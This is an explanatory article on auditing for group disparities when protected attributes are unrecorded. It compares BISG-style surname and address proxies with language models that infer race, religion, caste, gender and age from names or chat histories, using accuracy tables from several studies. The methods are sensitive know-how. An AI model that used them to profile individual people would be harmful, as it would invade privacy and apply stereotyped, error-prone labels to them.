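# Inferring an unrecorded protected attribute from text with a language model, and using the result to compare groups

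## Why the attribute is missing and what a proxy is asked to do

Law or ethics forbids treating people unfairly because of protected attributes such as race, sex, age and religion. Checking for unfair treatment requires comparing how different groups fare, which requires a record of who belongs to which group. Often there is no such record. Auditors and researchers then use a proxy, which is a prediction used in place of the missing attribute. They have long based these predictions on surnames and addresses, and they now also make them by giving a language model a name or a piece of writing.

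A US car lender may want to know whether it turns down Black applicants more often than White ones, but federal rules generally bar it from asking applicants their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes credit card and car lenders that had to show they did not discriminate but could not collect the data needed to show it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, dealt with the missing data by using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and place of residence. Those estimates helped support a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally Financial. The bureau has since stopped looking for neutral-seeming practices that disproportionately harm one group, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A chatbot operator that wants to know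 whether its answers serve one religious group worse than another also has no record of its users' religion, but it does have a great deal of their writing.

Besides legal bans, *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) cites privacy and the sensitivity of the question as reasons the attribute is missing. Most US states, including California, do not ask for race when citizens register to vote, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes. Asking later takes effort, and *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) reports low response rates to voluntary questions. It also warns that communities with bad experiences of official data collection may refuse more often than others. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the health records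 of 5.86 million US patients to their census answers. Race was missing from the health records of 17.7% of White patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so dropping the patients with no recorded race changes the mix of people being compared.

### The terms, on 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Stratification means splitting the applicants by group to measure the outcome within each. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, here 20 percentage points.

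The lender cannot see the true groups. It has a proxy that gives each applicant a hard label, either A or B. Suppose that someone later asks all 1,000 applicants which group they belong to and sets the answers against the labels. The result is a confusion matrix:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly A | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Truly B | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

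The base rate of group B, its true share of this population, is 20%. The proxy's sensitivity for group B, the share of true members it finds, is 70% (140 of 200). Its specificity, the share of non-members it correctly leaves out, is 95% (760 of 800). Overall, the proxy is right 90% of the time, but labeling everyone A would be right 80% of the time and find no one in group B.

The share of B labels that are correct also depends on the base rate. Here 140 of the 180 people labeled B, or 78%, belong to group B. In a town where only 50 people in 1,000 belong to group B, the same proxy, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would correctly label 35 of them B but also mislabel about 48 members of group A, so most of its B labels would be wrong.

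Many proxies first produce a probability, such as a 70% chance that an applicant belongs to group B. Analysts can use this probability directly or convert it to a hard label, either by choosing the most probable group or by setting a threshold such as 80%. For example, *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* uses credit reports, which don't record race, and assigns each borrower to the most probable group.

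Group probabilities are useful to the extent that they are calibrated for the population being studied, meaning that about 70% of the people in it who are given a probability of 70% belong to the group. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tests BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record. BISG gave 597 of them a probability between 50% and 60% of being Hispanic. Their average probability was 55%, but 279 of them, or 47%, had reported being Hispanic. The likely reason is that BISG draws on data for the whole population, and Hispanic people made up 14% of US adults but only 7% of applicants for home mortgages.

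### Counting, comparing and deciding

A proxy can count a group accurately even when it mislabels individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the invented lender example, the proxy misses 60 of the 200 members of group B and wrongly includes 40 members of group A, so it counts 180. If it had wrongly included 60, the count would have been exactly right, even though more labels would have been wrong.

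Adding up calibrated probabilities gives the right count for a group, with two people at 50% each counting as one member. In the mortgage data, the Hispanic probabilities summed to 11,516 people, 4% more than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic. Counting only the people who met an 80% threshold gave 8,314, which was 25% too few. Chasalow and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Florida's voter file, which contains self-reported race. Assigning every voter their most probable race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

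Measuring a gap requires more of a proxy than counting does, because each mislabelled person's outcome is counted in the wrong group. Suppose the lender approves mislabelled applicants at the same rate as everyone else in their true group. The 180 people labelled B are then 140 with a 60% approval rate and 40 with an 80% rate, which averages to 64.4%. The 820 labelled A average 78.5%. The measured gap is 14 points, while the true gap is 20. With the altered proxy that counted group B perfectly, the measured gap falls to 12.5 points, so an accurate count is not evidence of an accurate comparison. If the errors are correlated with the outcome, for example because approved members of group B are more likely than refused ones to be labelled A, the measured gap can be too large as well as too small.

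Group probabilities can enter the comparison without any labels. Chen and colleagues define a weighted estimate in which every applicant counts towards every group, in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. If $p_i$ is the probability that applicant $i$ belongs to group B, and $Y_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the estimated approval rate of group B is

$$\hat{\mu}_B = \frac{\sum_i p_i Y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

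Replacing $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ in the same sum gives the estimate for group A, and the difference between the two groups' estimates is the estimated gap. The analyst does not have to choose a threshold, but that alone does not make the estimate correct.

Deciding something about one person is the most demanding use of a proxy, because errors can't cancel out as they can across a group. Of the mortgage applicants whom the 80% threshold marked as Hispanic, 13% had reported being something else, and the threshold missed 35% of those who had reported being Hispanic. Errors of that size may be tolerable in a total, but they are hard to defend if the label decides who receives a refund or a letter. Auto Finance News, citing another report, relays a remark by Marc Elliott, lead author of the 2009 paper that introduced BISG, that the method is much more accurate at estimating how diabetes rates differ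 between Black and White people than at determining whether a particular person is Black. Bogen finds the same distinction in US healthcare, where inference is common for populations but discouraged for individuals.

### How BISG works

BISG was the standard method in the United States before language models, and it remains the usual point of comparison. The CFPB's version cleans the surname and looks it up in a Census Bureau list of 151,671 names, each held by at least 100 people. The list gives the racial breakdown of everyone with that name. Software then places the address in a small census area, or in a ZIP code if the address is imprecise. Census counts give the share of each racial group's national adult population that lives in that area. Bayes' rule uses these shares to update the surname's racial breakdown, giving a probability that the person belongs to each group.

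Write $r$ for race, $s$ for surname and $g$ for place. The surname list gives $P(r \mid s)$, the chance of each race given the name. To update it on the address, Bayes' rule calls for $P(g \mid r, s)$, for example the share of all Black Americans named Smith who live in one neighbourhood. No public table has that. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent given race: among Black Americans, Smiths are spread over the country in the same way as everyone else. Then $P(g \mid r, s)$ equals $P(g \mid r)$, which the census does supply. Multiplying the two known figures gives each group a weight, $w_r$, and a group's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

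$$w_r = P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r), \qquad P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The CFPB works this through for a person named Smith, using the whole of California as the place to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
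| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each one by that sum gives the last column. About 12% of adults live in California but only 6% of Black adults do, so the address lowers the chance that this Smith is Black from 22% to under 17%. It more than triples the chance that this Smith is Hispanic.

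How much surname and address each contribute depends on the group. In the mortgage data, the correlation between the predicted probability of being Black and reported race was 0.40 with surname alone, 0.58 with address alone and 0.70 with both. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so telling them apart depends heavily on the address. For Hispanic applicants, the correlation was already 0.78 with surname alone, and adding the address raised it only to 0.81. The full method was close to useless for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, with a correlation of 0.06.

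The independence assumption is BISG's weak point. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. BISG in effect assumes that Fort Lee's Asian residents have the same mix of surnames as Asian residents nationally. To measure the effect of this assumption, Greengard and Gelman built a version of BISG with exact figures for each ingredient, taken from the voter files themselves, so that any remaining error came from the assumption. In Florida, this version still undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties.

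Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds a term for the first name, $f$. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the formula, which multiplies each group's weight by $P(f \mid r)$, the share of the group with that first name:

$$P(r \mid s, f, g) = \frac{w_r\,P(f \mid r)}{\sum_k w_k\,P(f \mid k)}.$$

If a first name is three times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, the odds that the Californian Smith is White rather than Black drop from 4.3:1 to about 1.4:1. Using the first name requires a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and place are all independent of one another given race. That is doubtful for a category as broad as Asian/Pacific Islander, since families named Kim and families named Patel do not choose from the same first names.

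BIFSG also needs a table of first names. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides one with 4,250 names, compiled from mortgage applications. Such tables cover common names and a handful of broad groups, and few countries besides the United States have them. The CFPB had to leave out 12% of its mortgage sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the surname list. A language model can guess for any name in any country, and for categories that no census has tabulated.

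### Whose answer counts as true

Every error rate so far assumes a correct answer to check against, usually what people say about themselves. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that, for identity, these self-reports are the only way to learn how often a proxy errs. They add that an error rate from one setting does not carry over to another. For example, an analyst can learn little about a proxy's errors on users in India from a test on people who wrote US social science articles.

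Race in official records often looks self-reported when it isn't. Clinic receptionists sometimes fill in a patient's race by eye, and court and prison staff do so routinely. The form also affects what gets recorded. Ouyang and colleagues found about 125,000 patients with a single race in their health record who appear as multiracial in census data, and 86% of them came from large practices that had not recorded any multiracial patients. Among patients with an entry in both sources, the two disagreed for 8.0%. Even two Census Bureau surveys taken within a few years of each other disagreed for 5.1% of respondents, so Ouyang and colleagues don't treat either source as the truth. The choice of source changes the measured gap between groups. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients by the health records'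 labels, and 5.5 points more common by the census labels.

Sometimes the right standard is how others see a person. A host who turns away a guest because of a name and a photograph acts on an impression, not on the guest's own description. According to Bogen, Airbnb therefore used perceived race when it studied whether hosts accepted guests of different races equally often. But perception is a poor substitute when the question is about identity. Bogen cites healthcare research in which observers' judgments differed from self-reports in up to 66% of cases.

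For the invented lender, this changes the proxy's measured sensitivity. The proxy missed 60 of the 200 members of group B, a sensitivity of 70%. If a loan officer reading the same files would have taken 40 of those 60 for members of group A and placed everyone else correctly, then group B has 160 members as the officer perceives it. The proxy finds 140 of them, so with the same labels its sensitivity is 87.5%. The higher figure is relevant if the concern is that the officer is prejudiced, and the lower one if the concern is that the lender's rules work against people in group B whether or not anyone notices their membership.

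## Predicting group membership from names

A language model doesn't need the tables that BISG relies on. The analyst gives the model a name, a place if the records have one, and a list of permitted categories, then asks it to choose one category, which serves as a hard label.

Noah Dasanaike, a political scientist at Harvard, published the fullest tests of this method in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (January 2026) and a revised, much extended version, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (October 2026). To classify US voters in the October version, Dasanaike told the model to act as an expert in onomastics, the study of names, gave it each person's full name, county and state, and told it to answer White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other, with no explanation. He set the model's temperature to 0 so that it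 returned its most probable answer.

These models learned from trillions of words of books, news and web pages, which often mention people by full name next to their religion, nationality or ethnic group. Nobody trained them specifically to classify names. Dasanaike reasons that if this knowledge makes the method work, first names and rare surnames should help the model, the method should work in other countries, and extra training on labelled names should add little to a capable model. Accuracy should also drop where groups share names, because a shared name gives any method less information about which group a person belongs to.

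### Florida and North Carolina

Voters in both states can report their race when they register. Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each state, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. Because the groups are the same size, overall accuracy is the average of the four groups' sensitivities. Asian voters therefore count as much as White voters, who make up about 60% of both electorates. BISG does best on White voters, so it scores lower on this sample than in most published tests.

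The best model in the main test was Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model from Google. The table shows the percentage of voters that Gemini and BISG each labelled correctly, given different amounts of information. BISG needs a location, so it has no entry where the county was left out.

| Information used | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
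|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full name and county | 83.8 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 78.4 |
| Full name only | 82.8 | – | 82.3 | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Surname only | 69.7 | – | 68.3 | – |

In the January version, Dasanaike found that Gemini led BISG by about 15 points, but Gemini had the voters' first and middle names and BISG did not. The October version adds a form of BISG that uses those names, and Gemini's lead drops to 5.8 points in Florida and 5.1 in North Carolina. Nearly two-thirds of the original lead therefore came from the extra names rather than the language model. When both methods have only surname and county, Gemini leads by 7.8 points in Florida and 5.4 in North Carolina.

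Even the fairer comparison may overstate BISG's performance. The first- and middle-name tables in the usual BISG software come from the voter files of six Southern states, including Florida and North Carolina, so they already include data on these electorates. BISG may do worse elsewhere. However, US name tables have improved. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes Census Bureau files released in April 2026 that give the racial breakdown of 53,616 first names, more than twelve times as many as the mortgage-based table had.

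Removing the county lowers Gemini's score by only about one point when the model has the full name, but by about six when it has only the surname. The first name supplies much of the information that BISG gets from an address. This matters to an auditor who has customers' names but not their addresses.

The averages hide large differences between groups. This table shows each method's sensitivity for each group, as a percentage, with full names and county:

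| Group | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 88.4 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
| Black | 81.7 | 67.0 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 81.2 |
| Asian | 72.8 | 60.4 | 84.5 | 74.4 |

Gemini correctly labelled about 15 percentage points more of the Black voters and 10 to 12 points more of the Asian voters than BISG did, but 8.5 points fewer of the White voters. In an electorate that is 60% White, that drop removes more correct labels than a 15-point gain adds in a group a third the size, so BISG could still be right more often in North Carolina as a whole.

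Part of Gemini's advantage comes from people whose surnames are missing from BISG's list. Of the 20,000 voters in the two samples combined, 2,288 had a surname that was not on the 2010 census list. Gemini labelled 86.5% of them correctly, compared with 42.9% for surname-based BISG, which could use only their county. These people are 11% of the combined sample but account for about a third of Gemini's lead over surname-based BISG. Dasanaike and Imai found that the list's cutoff of 100 bearers disproportionately excludes names from immigrant communities.

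Married names cause errors in any method that relies on surnames. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG, on voters in six states. It correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. North Carolina's old voter files allowed a direct check because they show the surname a woman used before she changed it. Among Hispanic women living with a man of another race who shared their new surname, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% using the new surname and 50.6% using the old one. A language model given only the married name uses the same misleading evidence.

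### Choosing a model and a prompt

The result depends heavily on which model does the labelling. For the October version, Dasanaike ran 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states, adding Alabama and South Carolina. Each model used its lowest reasoning setting, so it wrote little or no intermediate working before answering. Thirty of the 35 beat surname-based BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the stronger version of BISG, which adds first and middle names, in all four. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) beat that version in any state.

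Newer or larger models were not reliably more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna scored below its much older GPT-4o in every state. In Florida, the largest Qwen model in the panel, with 2.4 trillion parameters, got 66.7% right, while a Qwen model with 27 billion got 72.4%. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 got 80.3% right there, up from 43.5% for Muse Spark 1.2.

More reasoning helped some models and ruined others. These are percentages correct over all four states, where BISG with first and middle names averages about 76%:

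| Model | Lowest reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 77.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.2 | 33.0 |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the voters White, although only 25% were. It gave at most 9% any other label, so it missed at least seven in eight of the voters from other groups. Some leaning towards White is reasonable for ambiguous names in a country where most people are White, even though it lowers accuracy on a balanced sample. But many of the voters the model missed had names that BISG places easily. An auditor who used this setting without checking it would have had very few people in minority groups to compare.

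Wording mattered less, as long as the prompt named the task and the categories. Dasanaike tried six prompts on 2,000 Florida voters, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored between 77.2% and 80.8% with all six. A detailed prompt with advice on naming conventions changed each model's score by less than two points compared with the standard prompt. With a minimal prompt that gave only the name and place, GPT-4o answered outside the five categories for 1,842 of the 2,000 voters. Dasanaike wrote all the prompts with the help of Gemini 3.0 Flash, which may have given that model a small advantage.

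Adding labelled examples to the prompt is a common way to improve a model's answers, but here five examples lowered GPT-4o's score from 74.9% to 47.8%, mostly because it gave more invalid answers. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, found a smaller drop in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 mini chose among 99 nationalities. With a plain prompt, the model was right for 75.9% of names, compared with 48.1% for the best conventional classifier, which was trained on about 60,000 labelled names. Adding examples lowered the model's accuracy to 73.0%, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 70.9%. Making it choose a continent, then a region, then a country lowered accuracy to 61.9%, probably because it could not recover from a wrong first choice. Asking it to review its first answer raised accuracy slightly, to 77.6%.

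In Inoshita's results, the model was right 71.5% of the time when asked directly for one of 14 world regions, less often than when asked for nationality. Because a correct nationality implies a correct region, an analyst who needs broad groups may do better to ask for narrow ones and combine them afterwards.

A prompt can include information for which BISG has no table. In a January test on 300 Florida voters, Dasanaike found that adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, a difference of six people. Adding age produced one more correct prediction, and replacing the county with a ZIP code produced none. Adding party is risky for so small a gain, because if the analyst later compares party registration between the predicted groups, the groups will already be partly based on it.

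### Inference or recall

North Carolina posts its voter file online, with names and races. A model trained on the file might recall a voter's race instead of inferring it. Its accuracy on these voters would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on people whose details were never published. Dasanaike checked for such recall in several ways.

One test for recall used states whose files have never been online. Alabama charges about $37,000 for its file, and South Carolina restricts access. In the 35-model panel, Gemini 3.0 Flash beat surname-based BISG by 10.0 points in Alabama and 10.8 in South Carolina. It led by 10.5 points in North Carolina, where recall would be easiest.

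Another check compared people who registered in North Carolina during 2025, after the model's training data ended, with people who had registered by 2010. Gemini was right for 81.8% of the 2025 registrants and 84.5% of the earlier ones. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the test rules out a large effect of recall but not a small one.

Dasanaike also invented voters by shuffling first names and surnames within each racial group, so that the full names matched nobody in the files. Gemini was slightly more accurate on the invented names than on the real ones, at 84.5% against 82.0% in North Carolina and 84.2% against 83.2% in Florida. This suggests that it was not relying on memorised records. Its high accuracy on surnames missing from the census list also suggests this, since there is the least to memorise about rare names.

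It is harder to rule out that a model is recalling what it knows about a person when that person is a public figure. On 1,000 local elected officials, Gemini reached 90.4% accuracy with name and city, compared with 88.8% for an earlier method that combined names with photographs and 84.5% for BISG. Dasanaike argues against recall because it would have widened Gemini's lead over BISG, and the lead was smaller than among ordinary voters. But about 65% of the officials are White, which alone narrows the gap between the two methods. Removing the city also lowered Gemini's accuracy by nine points, whereas removing the county lowered it by only about one point for ordinary voters. We would expect this if the city helped the model recognise the person, although it isn't proof. A test on politicians or celebrities is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on loan applicants.

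### Outside the United States

Lebanon's voter file, which is not readily available online, records each person's religious sect. Dasanaike took 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 66.5% of them correctly, compared with 14% for guessing and between 44.6% and 55.5% for five other models. Gemini correctly identified 97.2% of the Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 43.2% of the Greek Orthodox and 34.2% of the Greek Catholics, whose naming customs have converged. No independent table of Lebanese surnames by sect exists, so Dasanaike built one from the voter file, leaving out the voter being classified each time. BISG with this table and the same regions was about 63% accurate. Gemini's accuracy is only slightly higher, so its main advantage in Lebanon is that it needs no such table.

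Even with the same model and categories, accuracy depends on how much the names reveal. Dasanaike asked Gemini to sort people in India into four official caste categories. It correctly classified 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, but only 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names carry fewer such markers. Gemini was also given an easier task, distinguishing members of Scheduled Castes from members of Scheduled Tribes among 131 members of parliament who hold seats reserved for one or the other. It got 99.2% right, but it may have recalled some of them because they are national politicians.

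Neighbouring countries share names, as neighbouring sects do. *NameBERT* (2026) gives the example of Andrey Ivanov, a name found in both Ukraine and Russia. In its test, GPT-5 picked the right country out of 99 for 58.6% of names, but the right one of 12 broad groups for 79.1%. When Inoshita's model picked the wrong country, it also tended to pick one in the right region. Confusing Ukrainians with Russians would undermine a study comparing those two groups, but would not affect one comparing Europeans with Asians.

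For six more countries, Dasanaike had no individual answers to check against, so he compared group totals with official statistics. Gemini's estimates of India's religious shares were off by 0.3 percentage points on average. Gemini put Armenia's Yezidi minority at 1.0%, against 1.2% in the census. It did badly on Indigenous Costa Ricans, many of whom have Spanish names, finding 0.2% instead of 2.4%. In Uganda, it put the Baganda, the largest ethnic group, at 24.7% of the population instead of 16.5%, as one would expect if a model assigns ambiguous names to the biggest group.

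These totals are weaker evidence than the Lebanese test, since a total can be right when many individual labels are wrong. The samples were also small. The January version describes between 500 and 1,000 names per country, and nearly all of Gemini's figures are unchanged in the October version. Gemini's 1.0% for the Yezidis is therefore based on five to ten names, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained twice as many.

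An analyst studying a new country usually has no true labels to test whether names there are distinctive enough to predict group membership. Dasanaike suggests running several models on the same names and measuring how often they agree. Across eight settings, the ranking by agreement among three models was almost identical to the ranking by their accuracy. But the agreement rate is not an estimate of accuracy. In Florida, the models gave the same answer 86.4% of the time but were right only 75.2% of the time, because they often made the same mistake. High agreement can justify paying for a validation sample, but the analyst still needs that sample to measure accuracy.

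### Teaching a small model

Labelling millions of names with a large commercial model is expensive and sends personal data to an outside company. A small model can run on the analyst's own computer, but it does badly at this task unless it is trained for it. Dasanaike had Gemini 3.0 Flash label 1,200 Florida names, which cost a few cents, and then trained small models to reproduce those labels.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 600 million parameters. Before training, it was right for 7.3% of the test names. Random guessing among four groups would score 25%, so the model was presumably failing to return a usable category most of the time. After training on 1,200 of Gemini's labels, it scored 75.7%, compared with 83.3% for Gemini itself. Training on the same number of voters' self-reported races instead gave 76.0%, only slightly better than training on Gemini's labels.

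The method worked less well in Lebanon, where 800 labelled names raised the same small model from 4.5% to 53.5%, far below Gemini's 76.0%. Dasanaike suggests that the small models contain too little information about Arabic names. This fits the original expectation about world knowledge, because a few hundred labels can show a model which categories to use but contain too few names to teach it a country's naming customs. A small model also learns its teacher's mistakes, so it needs its own check against a validation sample.

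A large model can also supply names instead of labels. *NameBERT* uses one to generate extra names from countries that are scarce in its training data, and trains a small classifier on the enlarged set. Chasalow and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for lists of surnames typical of each racial group and kept the 1,000 it returned most often. These lists are too crude to use as labels; the Asian list includes "Lee", for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. Their method, ℓBISG, uses the lists to sort all surnames into clusters of similar names. It then estimates how often members of each group have names in each cluster by comparing where the cluster is common with where the group lives. Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a group probability for every person. The method doesn't require giving anyone's record to the language model, and in Florida and North Carolina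 its results were about as accurate as those of standard BISG.

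## Predicting group membership from what people write

Many datasets have no names but contain people's writing, such as the messages a chatbot operator holds. An analyst can ask a language model to infer the attribute from this text, as from a name. But text has no equivalent of the census surname list, and one message may reveal its writer's age almost exactly while a thousand others reveal nothing about their writers' ages.

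### Four kinds of evidence

In an invented message to a chatbot, a user writes, "I'm a grandmother of three and I left school in 1976, so computers passed me by. Could you maybe help me with a wee speech for my grandson's first communion? It's a lovely occasion, isn't it?"

A writer who calls herself a "grandmother" states her sex explicitly, so the model only has to detect the word. The inference could still be wrong if the user were drafting the message for someone else.

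The school-leaving date is circumstantial evidence of age. Most people in Britain leave school between 16 and 18, so the writer was probably born between 1958 and 1960 and is in her mid to late sixties in 2026. Such inferences depend on knowledge of the world. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a Reddit user who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual turn.

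A text about a first communion suggests a Catholic family. Topics can also be evidence of age. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) linked posts on X to survey answers from the people who wrote them. News and social issues were the subject of 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by those aged 65 or over.

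Style and dialect can also indicate group membership. "Wee" points to Scotland or Northern Ireland. "Maybe", "lovely" and "isn't it" are weak evidence that the writer is a woman, since *It's How You Ask* (2026) lists hedges, expressive adjectives and tag questions among the features more common in women's language. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested software that matches texts to their authors. When they removed the true author from the list of candidates, the software tended to pick someone who shared a demographic characteristic with the author, which suggests that groups differ in style. The differences can depend on the subject. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), male and female novelists described female characters in similar terms, but men gave male characters fewer feminine attributes than women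 did.

When evidence is weak, the best guess depends on the base rate. Suppose the message did not include the word "grandmother", and that women are twice as likely as men to write in its style. If half of the chatbot's users are women, the chance that a woman wrote it is 67%. If only 20% are, the chance is 33%, and the best hard label is "man". The model would then mislabel every woman who writes this way, even though it had weighed the evidence correctly.

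### Whole histories

Research on using language models to infer personal attributes from text began with Staab and colleagues, who studied it as a threat to privacy. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including sex and age. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its answers correct overall, 97.8% for sex and 78.3% for age.

These figures cover only the easier cases. The researchers labeled the users themselves by reading the same comments as GPT-4, plus the forum names, and kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 279 of the 520 users for sex and 120 for age. If GPT-4 had guessed the sex of the other 241 users no better than a coin toss, its accuracy over all 520 would have been about 76%.

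For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers (456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan). They took each volunteer's true age bracket, gender and country from survey answers and platform records. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, flagged messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, and the researchers removed them. The same model then predicted each user's attributes from the remaining messages and gave a short reason for each answer.

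They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of a group's labels that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A group's F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low if either one is low. Weighted F1 averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size. The table compares Llama with always guessing the largest group and with a conventional classifier trained on labelled histories from the same volunteers:

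| Attribute | Largest group | Trained classifier | Llama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama had no training on these users, yet it beat the trained classifier easily on country and gender. On age it was barely ahead. A score of 0.76 for gender also hides a large difference between men and women, which the confusion matrix shows:

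| | Labelled women | Labelled men | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

The model correctly labelled only half of the women, compared with 89% of the men, and labelled nearly all of the other women as men. If an auditor used these labels, almost a quarter of the 237 people in the group labelled as women would be men.

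For age, recall fell from 69% in the 18–24 bracket to 51% at 25–34 and 35% at 35–44. Llama correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

When Llama predicted country, its recall was 95% for India, 81% for Brazil, 75% for Nigeria and 53% for Pakistan. It could name any country, and 113 of its 200 wrong or unusable answers were the United States or the United Kingdom. Most of the others were India. Listing the four possible countries in the prompt would probably have prevented the American and British answers, but an operator with users worldwide could not do that.

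Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the reasons that Llama gave and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Questions about coding, Linux, cybersecurity or finance indicated a man.
- Advanced technical skill indicated someone in the United States or the United Kingdom.
- Fluent English without local words or currency indicated an American.
- An interest in modern software or career tools indicated a young person. Users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software ended up in younger brackets.

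A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The errors do fit the stereotypes, since Llama mislabelled 46% of women as men but only 8% of men as women. But a general tendency to answer "male" would produce the same imbalance, so the error counts alone are not enough to conclude that technical topics caused it.

Stereotype-driven errors also make the predicted groups unrepresentative. If the model classifies women who ask about Linux as men, the predicted women are those with more stereotypically feminine interests. An auditor who then compared how well the chatbot answered each group would partly be comparing technical questions with other questions.

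### Single posts

At the other extreme, Pagan and colleagues asked three models to infer the writer's attributes from a single short post, in a side experiment to their study of recommendation systems. They used 10,000 posts, averaging 92 characters, by 1,000 members of a panel run by the polling company YouGov. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for 75% to 99%, so the usable results are mostly from Claude.

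Claude identified race correctly 79% of the time, which is no better than always answering "White" without reading the posts, because 79% of the authors were White. The accuracy of always naming the largest group is called the majority-class baseline. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors, 17% of Black authors and between 0% and 3% of those in each remaining group.

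Claude answered "Black" at least four times as often for Black authors as for White authors, because 96% of its answers for White authors were "White" and at most 4% could have been "Black". The posts therefore contained some evidence of race, and Pagan and colleagues' conclusion that Claude had essentially no ability to tell the smaller groups apart is a little too strong for Black authors. However, a comparison based on these labels would still leave out five in six of the posts by Black authors.

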